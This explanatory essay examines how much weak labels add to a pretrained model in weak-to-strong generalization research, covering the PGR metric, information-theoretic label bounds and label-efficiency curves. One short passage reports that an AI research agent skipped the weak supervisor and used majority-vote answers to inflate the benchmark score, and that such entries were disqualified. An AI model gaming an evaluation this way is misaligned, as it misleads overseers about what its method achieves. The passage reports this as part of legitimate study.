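# How Much Weak Labels Add to What a Pretrained Model Already Knows

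## What does it mean for weak labels to add information?

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of one task, such as judging whether an answer to a question is correct. Each example pairs an input with a label, the output the model should give. Researchers treat gold labels as correct and score against them. A weak label comes from a source that is often wrong, such as a small model or a person working outside their expertise.

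Gold labels are scarce for hard problems. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that even people who have a PhD, or are studying for one, get some specialised physics questions wrong as much as 40% of the time. This makes it useful that a pretrained model fine-tuned on weak labels often ends up more accurate than the labels. That accuracy may come from the labels, or the model may have been able to do most of the task before fine-tuning.

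### The weak-to-strong experiment

The standard experiment dates from December 2023, when a team at OpenAI wanted to simulate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) used a small model in place of the people. For a typical language task, they split a dataset in half and fine-tuned the small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with gold labels. The weak supervisor then labelled the second half, making some mistakes. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels alone. To get a ceiling, they also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on gold labels. They tested all three models against gold labels on fresh examples.

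Their summary statistic is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%. The student has closed 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that does as well as it would with gold labels gets 1.

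The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. In nearly every setting, the student beat its supervisor. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a training term that reinforces the student's confident predictions even where they contradict the weak label. On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor.

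By 2026, the best methods closed almost the whole gap on some benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) filtered out unreliable weak labels and matched or beat gold-label training in six of eight world-knowledge settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, AI agents searched for methods and reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, against 0.23 for human-tuned methods. Success does not carry over reliably to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports no significant gain when the team tried one of the agents' methods on the production model Claude Sonnet 4, and in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students did worse than their supervisors on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

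### Why PGR does not measure the labels' share

PGR compares the student with its supervisor. Measuring what the labels contributed requires comparing the student with the same student without labels, which PGR does not do.

The student in the earlier example scored 80%. If the large model already scores 79% with a decent prompt and no labels, the weak labels added one point. The student's PGR is still 0.5, but prompting alone would have given 0.45.

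Hase and colleagues raised this objection early on. They were studying a related question, whether training on easy problems helps with hard ones, and found that a large model with no training on the task far outperformed a smaller trained one. They therefore measured gains relative to the large model with no task training, and divided the gain from training on easy data by the gain from training on hard data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the same kind of baseline for weak labels, and they report enough accuracies to calculate PGR as well. The table covers four of their students on world-knowledge questions, each trained on unfiltered weak labels.

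| Student | Weak supervisor | Student, untrained | Student, weak labels | Student, gold labels | PGR | Points added by weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 43.1 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 0.91 | 5.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 0.97 | 6.6 |

The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 students have almost the same PGR, but the weak labels added more than four times as many points to the smaller one. The 13-billion-parameter student would have had a PGR of 0.81 with no training. PGR gives the labels' share correctly only in the first row, where student and supervisor start out as the same model. In the Qwen3 row, however, the weak labels did add most of what gold labels would have added.

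The labels' contribution can also be negative. On chess, Burns and colleagues found that some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Such a student can still beat its supervisor, in which case its PGR is positive.

On a set of math problems, one of the agents searching for better methods found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak supervisor and told the student to pick that answer. Anthropic disqualified such entries, but they show that a method can raise PGR without using any weak labels.

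PGR was a reasonable choice for testing whether a model can outperform a poor supervisor, but a PGR of 0.8 does not mean that the labels supplied 80% of the improvement.

### The marginal contribution

A better measure here is the marginal contribution of the labels, which is the student's performance after training on them minus its no-label baseline. The no-label baseline is the best performance the same student reaches without any task labels. In the worked example, the marginal contribution is 80 − 79 = 1 point.

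In practice, most of the difficulty comes from the word "best." An untrained model with a clumsy prompt sets the baseline too low, so the labels are credited with a gain that a better prompt would have produced. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that all their models scored 0.0% on chess puzzles before training. Burns and colleagues, who wrote their puzzles as move lists like those in the pretraining data, found the untrained model a strong baseline. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is weak evidence, but a score of exactly zero suggests that the models may have been failing to answer in the required form. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, treat learning the answer format as an early phase of fine-tuning, separate from learning the task. Even a good prompt may set the baseline too low, because label-free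 training, as in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), has matched fine-tuning on gold labels in some tests, according to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026). The last column of the table is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the weak labels added.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure. Suppose a student gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on every test question before training and 0.9 after. Its accuracy is 100% both times, because the correct label is always the most probable, even though the student has improved. The improvement does show up in codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit a label using the model's predictions. Codelength equals minus log2 of the probability the model gave to that label. Here it falls from 0.74 to 0.15 bits, so the marginal contribution is 0.59 bits per test label.

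In either unit, the marginal contribution is not a fixed property of a set of labels. It depends on the student, the training method and the labels already used. Write P(S, M, D) for the test performance of student S after training by method M on labels D. The contribution of a further batch L is then

P(S, M, D + L) − P(S, M, D)

and when D is empty, the second term is the no-label baseline.

The student probably matters most. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on hundreds of checkpoints (versions saved partway through pretraining) from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors, but students with more than a certain amount of pretraining began to succeed, a change the paper describes as a phase transition. To explain this, the paper treats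 a concept as a direction in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts from a random direction doesn't find the right one even with gold labels. If pretraining has left the student near the right direction, weak labels move it closer until the supervisor's bias prevents further progress. The theorem assumes that the concept is too hard to learn from scratch with the available data, which is part of what it concludes, so the checkpoint results are stronger evidence.

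A related result comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers and training reinforces those that a checker marks as correct. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with heavy mathematical pretraining, on only eight problems. By the time its training reward levelled off, its score on a standard mathematics test had risen by 29.7 points. At the same step, a run on 2,048 problems did no better on average across two such tests. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which lacks the specialised pretraining, gained 10.8 points from eight problems and needed at least 512 to generalize meaningfully. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model had already solved at least once in 16 attempts, so the correct answers were within its reach before training.

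How much weak labels add depends heavily on the method. Burns and colleagues' confidence term more than tripled the median PGR with the same students and the same weak labels. It also depends on which labels the student has already seen. If either of two batches would take a student from 50% to 85% by itself, and both together would take it to 86%, then whichever batch comes first adds 35 points and the other adds one.

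### Selection and teaching

We can know how much the weak labels contributed without knowing what kind of contribution they made. There are two ways to interpret it, both of which use the idea of a concept. A concept is a rule that assigns a label to every input, such as "this answer is correct" or "this answer sounds confident".

On the first reading, called selection, the student already has the right concept among many others, and the labels only determine which one it applies. Someone might hand you a box of holiday photographs with a few already sorted into two piles, and you see that one pile is indoors and the other outdoors. You could already tell indoors from outdoors, so you only needed the examples to see which distinction was wanted, and one photograph in the wrong pile would hardly have misled you.

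The second reading is teaching, in which the labels are evidence for a rule or fact that the student did not have. For example, a newcomer to mushroom picking learns from a neighbour which local species are safe to eat. Each species is a separate lesson, and if the neighbour is wrong about one, the newcomer knows nothing that could correct the mistake.

Burns and colleagues explained their results by selection, arguing that a strong pretrained model should already represent the tasks of interest, so the supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows". A 2025 forum post that shares their title, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot learn the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. The post adds that this explanation requires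 something close to the desired behaviour to have been in the pretraining data.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, put a similar distinction into mathematical form. If training maximises a reward R while a penalty of strength β holds the model near its starting point, then for two possible answers a and b

log-odds of a over b after training = log-odds before + (R(a) − R(b)) / β

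This kind of training reweights answers that the model could already give, and reweighting alone can produce a large increase in test scores. For example, an answer that starts out a thousand times less likely than another becomes equally likely once its reward is higher by about 6.9β, which is β times the natural logarithm of 1,000.

The line between selection and teaching is blurry because a language model gives almost any string of words some probability above zero, so strictly speaking it can already produce almost any answer. Li and Liu therefore count a behaviour as available only if the model can produce it with a realistic amount of sampling, search and training. Where the line falls depends partly on what amount counts as realistic.

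Weak labels can also make a large marginal contribution without teaching the model a new ability. Burns and colleagues took an image model pretrained on unlabeled pictures and trained a simple classifier on its internal features, using labels from AlexNet, a much older network. The PGR was between 40% and 60%. The model had already learned features that separate the classes, but it needed labels to match those features to class names, so the labels were bound to add a lot of accuracy. Donoway and colleagues add that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, and that accuracy may rise with more data in both cases. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as probes of the student's internal activations.

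The answer affects where effort should go. If weak labels mostly select a concept the student already knows, a few careful ones may be enough, and better labels help little once the student has settled on the right concept. If they mostly teach, their number and accuracy both matter, and any mistakes the student can learn will teach it something false. Hase and colleagues provide some support for the first view. They found that about ten easy examples in the prompt were often nearly as good as ten hard ones, and that across their experiments easy data usually recovered 70% to 100% of the improvement from hard data. But their easy examples were correctly labeled, so the result does not settle the question for weak labels.

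The difference between selection and teaching matters even more for the problem that started this research, which is how people can supervise a model that surpasses them. Selection could work because people would only have to indicate what they want from the model, whereas teaching would require them to supply knowledge they may not have.

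## How many labels does it take to pick out a concept the model already has?

If weak labels only select a concept the student already has, we can roughly calculate how many labels it should need. The calculation assumes that, before seeing any labels, the student assigns a probability to each concept it might apply. These probabilities form its pretrained prior, which describes how strongly it favours some ways of labelling the inputs over others. Real models don't store such a list of probabilities, but the calculation gives us a baseline for fine-tuning.

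Picking out a concept c takes −log2 P(c) bits of information, where P(c) is the concept's prior probability. Picking out one of 1,024 equally likely concepts takes 10 bits, because 1,024 = 2^10. If the right concept has a prior probability of 1/4, picking it out takes only 2 bits, even if thousands of other concepts share the remaining 3/4.

### Correct labels

If each wrong concept disagrees with the right one on half of the inputs, each correct label rules out about half of the wrong concepts that remain. With 1,023 wrong concepts at the start, about one is left after 10 labels, and after 17 the chance that any are left is below 1%.

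Concepts that resemble the right one take more labels to rule out. A concept that differs from the right one on only 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of fitting all of 10 correct labels, and that chance falls to 1% only after about 90 labels. But a student that learns this concept is wrong on only 5% of inputs.

### Labels with random errors

Now suppose the weak supervisor flips 20% of its labels at random. A mismatch with a label makes a concept less likely but no longer rules it out. When the right concept and a rival disagree on an input, the label matches the right concept with probability 0.8 and the rival with probability 0.2. Whichever concept it matches becomes four times as likely relative to the other, a shift of 2 bits. The average shift is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits towards the right concept. The two concepts disagree on half of the inputs, so each label contributes 0.6 bits on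 average.

If 20% of labels are wrong at random, and a single rival starts 10 bits ahead, or about a thousand times as likely, the right concept becomes as likely as the rival after about 17 labels. Picking one concept out of 1,024 takes more labels, because with so many rivals some will fit by luck. After 17 labels, the right concept typically matches about 14 of them. Any given wrong concept has only a 0.6% chance of doing as well, but there are 1,023 wrong concepts, so six or seven of them probably will. Each label carries at most 0.28 bits about the correct label, so 10 bits require at least 36 labels. High confidence takes more, but 110 labels are enough, because the chance that a given wrong concept fits n labels at least as well as the right one is at most 0.9^n, which brings the chance that any of the 1,023 does so below 1%.

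Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved a general bound of this kind. Their running example is a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers from past searches, some of which gave the wrong result. The learner has N candidate rules, and each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the input. The right rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs disagrees with more of them, namely η + ε(1 − 2η). The learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule is wrong on less than a fraction ε of inputs, provided the number of labels is at least

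m = 2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) × ln(2N/δ)

Label noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². Random errors shrink the gap between a right and a wrong rule to 1 − 2η times its size, and detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many observations. The factor is 2.8 when 20% of labels are wrong, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. At 50% the labels carry no information. The number of rules, N, matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm.

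For the example with 1,024 concepts, the bound requires 272 labels at 99% confidence. This is more than twice the 110 from the direct calculation, because the bound has to hold for any set of N rules. Laird had already found a better bound in 1987, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalizes his result to infinite sets of rules. It replaces ln N with the VC dimension, a measure of the set's flexibility, and keeps the same dependence on the noise.

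The learner doesn't need to know the error rate η in advance. The right rule disagrees with the labels at rate η, and every other rule disagrees at least as often, so the lowest disagreement rate among the rules estimates η.

### Can one label carry more than one bit?

Donoway and colleagues argue that a single yes-or-no label can remove many bits of uncertainty about which rule is right. The figure of ten correct labels for 10 bits suggests that each label carries at most one bit, which they call a common confusion.

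A surprising label can carry more than one bit. Suppose again that 1,024 concepts are equally likely, and that exactly one of them assigns "yes" to an input. A "yes" label rules out the other 1,023 concepts and so carries 10 bits, but the student should expect it only once in 1,024 times. A "no" label rules out one concept and carries about 0.001 bits. The average is 0.011 bits, compared with one bit if half of the concepts predicted "yes". Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) showed in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* that the average cannot exceed one bit under any prior, as long as the prior correctly describes how likely each concept is to be the right one.

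Donoway and colleagues illustrate their claim with an example they call hypothesis collapse, in which a learner has m equally likely hypotheses and sees one labeled example. They assume that only one hypothesis fits the label and that the hypotheses split evenly over the possible labels. Both assumptions can hold only if there are as many hypotheses as possible labels. With k possible labels, an even split means that m/k hypotheses predict each label, and since exactly one fits the observed label, m must equal k. With yes-or-no labels, that means two hypotheses, and the label carries exactly one bit.

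Without the even split, the example works for any m, but only if the label had a one-in-m chance of occurring. Mutual information, the average number of bits one variable carries about another, never exceeds the entropy of either variable. Donoway and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that the mutual information between the label and the hypothesis can be as large as log m even when the label has little entropy.

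This doesn't affect their practical point that a few examples are enough when the student has only a few concepts to choose from. They give the question "What is 2 + 2?", whose right response could be "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on the task. One example can show which kind of response is wanted. But that response is free text and can carry many bits, whereas most weak labels in these experiments amount to a yes or a no.

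### From bits to mistakes

Haussler and colleagues also relate the information in labels to the number of mistakes a learner makes. In their model, the labels are correct, the right concept is drawn at random from the learner's prior, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. If the next label carries I bits on average, the best possible learner gets it wrong with probability at most I/2. At 0.1 bits, its error rate is between 1.3% and 5%. So an ideal learner that would gain little information from further labels already predicts nearly all of them correctly.

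The total information a learner gets from labels cannot exceed the uncertainty in its prior. With 1,024 equally likely concepts, that limit is 10 bits, and the best learner makes at most five mistakes on average, however many inputs it sees. Haussler and colleagues also proved that if the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, each label's expected information is no greater than that of the label before it. An ideal learner that is only choosing among concepts it already has therefore gets most of the benefit early.

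A student's prior may be wrong. Haussler and colleagues handle this by adding a penalty to the bound on mistakes, equal to the divergence between the true prior and the learner's. If the right concept is always c, the bound is −log2 P(c). A learner that predicts by weighted majority makes a mistake only when concepts holding at least half of the remaining probability give the wrong label, and the correct label then eliminates all of them. The number of bits needed to pick out a concept is therefore also a limit on the mistakes made along the way. That limit is 2 for a concept with a prior of 1/4 and 10 for one with a prior of 1/1,024.

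### Information in the inputs

A student can learn about the task from the choice of inputs as well as from their labels. Suppose a teacher always picks an input to which only the right concept assigns "yes", and the student knows this. The student can then work out the concept from the input without seeing the label.

Ordinary fine-tuning data has a weaker version of this effect. Even without labels, a set of physics questions with proposed answers makes "this answer is correct" a more likely concept than "this text is in French". If the inputs raise the probability of the right concept from 1/1,024 to 1/4, they supply 8 of the 10 bits, and the labels need to supply only 2. A fair no-label baseline should therefore use the same inputs, because otherwise the comparison attributes the inputs' contribution to the labels.

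Castelli and Cover (1995, 1996) studied an extreme case, in which labels do nothing but name groups. The inputs come from two groups, one for each class. The learner has seen so many unlabeled inputs that it knows what both groups look like, but it doesn't know which group belongs to which class. Only one bit is missing. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, restate the result. With l labels, the error in excess of the unavoidable minimum falls roughly as e^(−Dl), where

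D = −ln( 2√(q(1 − q)) × ∫√(p1(x) p2(x)) dx )

Here q is the share of inputs in the first group, and p1 and p2 are the probability densities of the two groups. The integral measures their overlap, from 0 for groups with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. For two groups of equal size with an overlap of 0.5, D = ln 2, so each additional label halves the excess error. If the groups don't overlap, one correct label is enough.

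Random labeling errors make little difference. If the groups don't overlap and 20% of the labels are wrong, a majority vote of nine labels still names the groups correctly 98% of the time.

This is probably the clearest mathematical model of selection. For a pretrained student, pretraining plays the part of the unlabeled data, and the groups might be true and false answers as the model represents them internally. But the result depends on strong assumptions, which Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, list and then relax. Each group has to coincide exactly with one class, the learner has to know the distribution of the inputs, and there can be only two classes. (In the 1996 version, the learner knows the two groups but has to estimate their relative sizes.)

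More classes need more labels, because the learner has to see an example from each class. Dan and colleagues compare this to collecting a full set of coupons at random, which takes on the order of K log K draws for K coupons. That comes to about 29 labels for ten equally common classes and about 7,500 for a thousand. Needing many labels therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned a new concept from them.

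The assumption that groups and classes coincide is harder to satisfy. Sinha and Belkin analysed what happens when the learner's model of the groups is slightly wrong. The excess error still falls exponentially until it is about as large as the mismatch, then falls roughly as 1/√l, so that halving it takes four times as many labels. If a student's concept of a correct answer differs from the intended one on 3% of inputs, a handful of labels would bring the excess error down to around 3%, and removing the rest could take thousands. Once the labels have selected a boundary the student already has, reducing the error further means learning a new boundary, which requires labels near it that are accurate enough to show where it should go.

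In the worst case, the groups have little to do with the classes. For example, a student may have sorted answers by how confident they sound when the task is to judge whether they are correct. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, survey the theory and warn that unlabeled data can make a learner worse when its assumptions fail. They also describe a result by Seeger (2000) that unlabeled inputs should not change a learner's beliefs about the labelling rule if one set of unknown parameters determines the inputs and an independent set determines the labels. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) similarly found that unlabeled data gives no better guarantees on the number of labels needed without very strong assumptions about how the labels are distributed.

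Zhu (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, considered cases in which the same unknown parameters shape both inputs and labels. Under certain conditions, unlabeled examples then improve the learning rate as much as labeled ones. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) compares two sets of rules. In the first, the label is the value of one of n yes-or-no features, so the learner only has to pick the right feature from a short list. Knowing the distribution of the inputs can reduce the number of labels needed here by a factor of about log n. The second set contains every possible rule, so the label of one input gives no information about the label of any other, and knowing the distribution doesn't help.

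A language model's place on this range probably depends on the task. What people write depends partly on what is true, so pretraining on text should help a model separate true claims from false ones. Pretraining is unlikely to help it learn an arbitrary rule that a company recently invented for sorting its invoices.

### Errors that follow a rule

The calculations so far assume that the supervisor's errors are random. A small model's errors are more likely to follow a pattern. For example, the model might mark an answer as correct whenever the answer sounds confident. Suppose the weak labels follow such a rule exactly, the rule is one of the student's candidate concepts, and it differs from the truth on 20% of inputs. The labels are still 80% accurate, but every label now matches the rule on the inputs where the rule and the truth differ.

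If the student treats the errors as random with a 20% rate, it will eventually favour the supervisor's rule over the truth. Each label on an input where the two disagree shifts the odds by 2 bits towards the rule, and no label shifts them back. These inputs make up a fifth of the total, so the rule gains an average of 0.4 bits per label. If the truth starts with an advantage of 20 bits, which makes it about a million times as likely as the rule, the advantage is gone after about 50 labels. If the errors really were random, the truth would gain an average of 0.24 bits per label over the same rule.

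| Number of labels | Lead of the truth, random errors (bits) | Lead of the truth, errors that follow the rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 32 | 0 |
| 100 | 44 | −20 |
| 1,000 | 260 | −380 |

The advantage would last longer for a student with a higher assumed label error rate. At 40%, each disputed label would count for 0.58 bits and the advantage would last for about 171 labels, but the eventual outcome would be the same.

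This can happen even if the errors don't follow the rule every time. Angluin and Laird give an example with only two possible inputs, a and b, where a makes up 10% of cases. The right answer is "yes" for both. Labels are wrong 60% of the time on a and 48% of the time on b, so slightly more than half of all labels are correct. The right rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that answers "yes" only to b disagrees with 47.2%, so a learner that minimises disagreements will choose it once it has enough data. The outcome depends on whether most labels are wrong on the inputs where the two rules disagree, which can't be determined from overall accuracy.

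### Why real fine-tuning can turn out differently

On this calculation, a student fine-tuned on thousands of weak labels should copy its supervisor, and PGR should be close to zero. But students usually do better, as the previous section described. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of 25 datasets, and on the other four every model was already almost perfect.

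EleutherAI explains this in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the weak model's heuristics than for the truth, but the student's prior favours the truth. This seems right but incomplete, because enough labels would outweigh any fixed advantage in the prior. If each label favours the heuristics by 0.4 bits, the prior would have to favour the truth by 4,000 bits to offset 10,000 labels. Something else has to make the prior's advantage very large or the evidence weaker.

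The supervisor's errors may not form a simple rule from the student's point of view. If they have no pattern, specifying which 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong takes about 7,200 bits. Matching those labels would gain the student only 4,000 bits, so learning the errors isn't worthwhile, and they are effectively random. Real supervisors are presumably somewhere in between, making some errors that the student can easily predict and others that it can't.

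The labels may also be weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. In these experiments they are usually probabilities, and a supervisor may be less sure of its answer when it is wrong. If it gives its wrong answers a probability of only 0.6, each one shifts the odds by 0.4 bits instead of 2, and the 20-bit advantage lasts for 250 labels. The confidence term that Burns and colleagues added has a similar effect. In EleutherAI's version, the student's own prediction is rounded to yes or no, then averaged with the weak label to give the training target. If the student is right and the supervisor is certain of the wrong answer, the target is 0.5, which favours neither answer. EleutherAI found that this term improved results on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

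The calculation also assumes that the student treats each error as independent evidence. A learner that allowed for the supervisor having a rule of its own would conclude from a run of similar errors that it had found that rule. It would then learn little about the truth from further errors of the same kind. Ordinary fine-tuning neither requires a model to reason this way nor rules it out.

Finally, fine-tuning doesn't necessarily use all the evidence in the labels. It changes the model's weights in small steps and usually ends after a few passes through the data. If the truth is easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's heuristics, the student will learn the truth first, and training may end before it has learned much of the heuristics. Burns and colleagues describe this in terms of a concept's salience, meaning how readily a student uses it with little or no instruction. They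 also found that in some cases the student's accuracy on gold labels began to fall before the end of training, as the student started to imitate the supervisor's errors. The calculation predicts this shift toward imitation, but it happens much more slowly in real students.

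## How does performance rise with the number of labels?

An ideal learner that only chooses among concepts it already has gets most of the benefit from its first labels. To see whether a real student behaves this way, researchers draw a label-efficiency curve, which plots test performance against the number of training labels. A curve that jumps after a few labels and then levels off is sometimes taken as evidence that the ability was already in the model. For example, s1-32B gained strong reasoning skills from fine-tuning on only 1,000 worked solutions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that the ability must therefore have been latent after pretraining, and that fine-tuning "merely surfaces it". Training on all 59,000 available examples brought no substantial further gain.

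This is plausible, but a curve can be steep for other reasons, and some of them come from how the researcher drew it.

### Drawing the curve

The researcher trains fresh copies of one pretrained model on increasing numbers of labels and tests every copy on the same gold-labeled examples. Performance usually changes most at small label counts, so each count should be a roughly constant multiple of the one before. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) used 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 labels for each of 30 tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the student.

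Each training set should contain all of the smaller ones. If the researcher draws the sets of 100 and 200 labels separately, the model trained on the larger set may do better only because its examples happen to be more typical. The researcher should also repeat the whole series with several random seeds, because performance with ten labels depends a lot on which ten are drawn.

The number of labels used should include validation labels, which are the gold labels that a researcher uses to choose settings or to decide when to stop training. A student model that trains on 16 labels and stops at its best score on 500 others has used 516. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) therefore trains a second model directly on the gold validation labels, and counts the weak labels as useful only if training with them gives a significantly better model than this one.

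Finally, the curve should start at zero labels to show what the first batch added. The zero-label score should come from prompting the original model, because researchers who turn a language model into a classifier often replace its output layer with a new, random one. Before training, such a classifier's predictions are random however much the model learned in pretraining, and part of the early rise comes from fitting the new layer.

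### Reading the curve

The simplest summary is the number of labels needed to reach a target score. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) found that small fine-tuned models needed about 100 labels on average to match large general models, and considerably more on tasks with two classes. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (2026), which is about models that control robots, instead reports the ratio between the numbers of demonstrations two models need to reach the same score. If one needs 100 and the other needs 25, the ratio is 4.

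The other two summaries are the slope, or how much each further batch adds, and the plateau, where more labels stop helping. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) assumes a standard formula that contains both. With n gold labels,

error = α n^(−β) + ε

Here ε is the plateau, the error that would remain with unlimited labels. The exponent β sets how fast the error falls towards ε. Halving the part of the error above ε takes four times as many labels if β is 0.5 and twice as many if β is 1.

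Real curves are often less regular than the formula. On some of Je and Raffel's tasks, accuracy rose almost at once, with 50 labels. On others it barely changed until the student had many more labels, then rose sharply, a shape the formula cannot describe. Accuracy at zero labels did not reliably indicate which kind of curve a task would have. In *Train After You Measure* (2026), a small model learned to sort one user's emails by type. Between successive label counts, its accuracy changed by 36.3, 3.0, 7.4, 0.7 and −2.4 points per 100 labels. The study had defined the plateau in advance as a slope below one point. The model reached it at 300 labels, but its accuracy then fell. The fall may be noise, since there were only 135 test emails and each one changes accuracy by 0.7 points.

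Je and Raffel summarise the curve by the area under it. They rescale each task so that the zero-label score is 0 and the best attainable score is 1, then average over label counts. An area near 1 means that a few labels provide almost all the improvement that labels can provide. This is useful for deciding how many labels to buy, but the rescaling hides how much the labels add. A task whose score rises from 50% to 90% can have the same area as one whose score rises from 89% to 90%. They also replace any fall in the curve with the best earlier score, reasoning that a practitioner would use fewer labels. With weak labels, it would be a mistake to remove falls, because a fall may mean that the student has begun to copy its supervisor's errors.

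### Comparing curves

A single curve mixes the effects of the labels, their errors and the student's pretraining. Separating them takes several curves on the same axes.

| Comparison | What the gap measures |
|---|---|
| Student with gold labels, and the same student with none | What correct labels add |
| Student with weak labels, and the same student with none | What weak labels add |
| Student with gold labels, and with weak labels for the same inputs | The cost of the supervisor's errors |
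| Student, and an untrained model of the same design, with the same labels | What pretraining contributes |

A smaller pretrained model can replace the untrained one, but it differs from the student in size as well as knowledge.

The performance gap between gold and weak labels can change with the number of labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) simulated a student trained on labels from a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate. With 75 weak labels, the student fitted all of them, including the wrong ones, and did about as well as the supervisor on new inputs. With 2,000, it did better than the supervisor. With 20,000, it outperformed the supervisor early in training, then got worse as training continued. Testing with only 75 labels would not have shown that the student could outperform its supervisor.

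In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained two models the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 arithmetic problems. One had been pretrained on web text and the other had not. The researchers varied the number of training problems containing zero from 1 to 1,024, not counting problems where zero appeared only as the last digit of an answer such as 10. They then tested the models on problems that contained zero. The pretrained model got more than 60% right after training with 64 examples containing zero, and more than 90% with 1,024.

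Zeng and colleagues measured the horizontal gap by estimating, through interpolation, how many examples the untrained model needed to match each score of the pretrained model. Pretraining reduced the number of examples needed by 48.5% on average over five seeds, with a 95% interval from 41% to 56%. Much of both models' performance therefore came from the labels. The pretraining text had no digits or mathematical symbols, apart from common dates and times, so the pretrained model's advantage probably came from general language ability rather than from arithmetic it had already read.

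### The MMLU scaling experiment

The best-known curves for pretrained students of different sizes come from Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. Their students were Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, and their task was a yes-or-no version of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They mainly wanted to find the best mix of gold and weak labels for a fixed budget, but their runs on gold labels alone show how the number of labels needed changes with the student.

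Neither 256 nor 1,024 gold labels reliably elicited Llama-3-8B's knowledge, but both amounts elicited most of Llama-3-70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini differed from the other two models in more than size. It had been through post-training, which may have made MMLU questions especially easy for it, and OpenAI's service may include its own optimisations. GPT-4o-mini also kept its original output layer, whereas the Llama models got new random ones. It may have scored close to 92% without fine-tuning, in which case the ten labels added almost nothing.

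The amount of training also varied, because Mallen and Belrose imitated OpenAI's service by letting the batch size and the number of passes through the data depend on the number of labels. They updated the model 112 times with 16 labels, 1,536 times with 1,024 labels, and only 1,024 times with 4,096 labels. The two Llama models make a fairer comparison, because both had new output layers and the same training schedule, and their results support the same trend.

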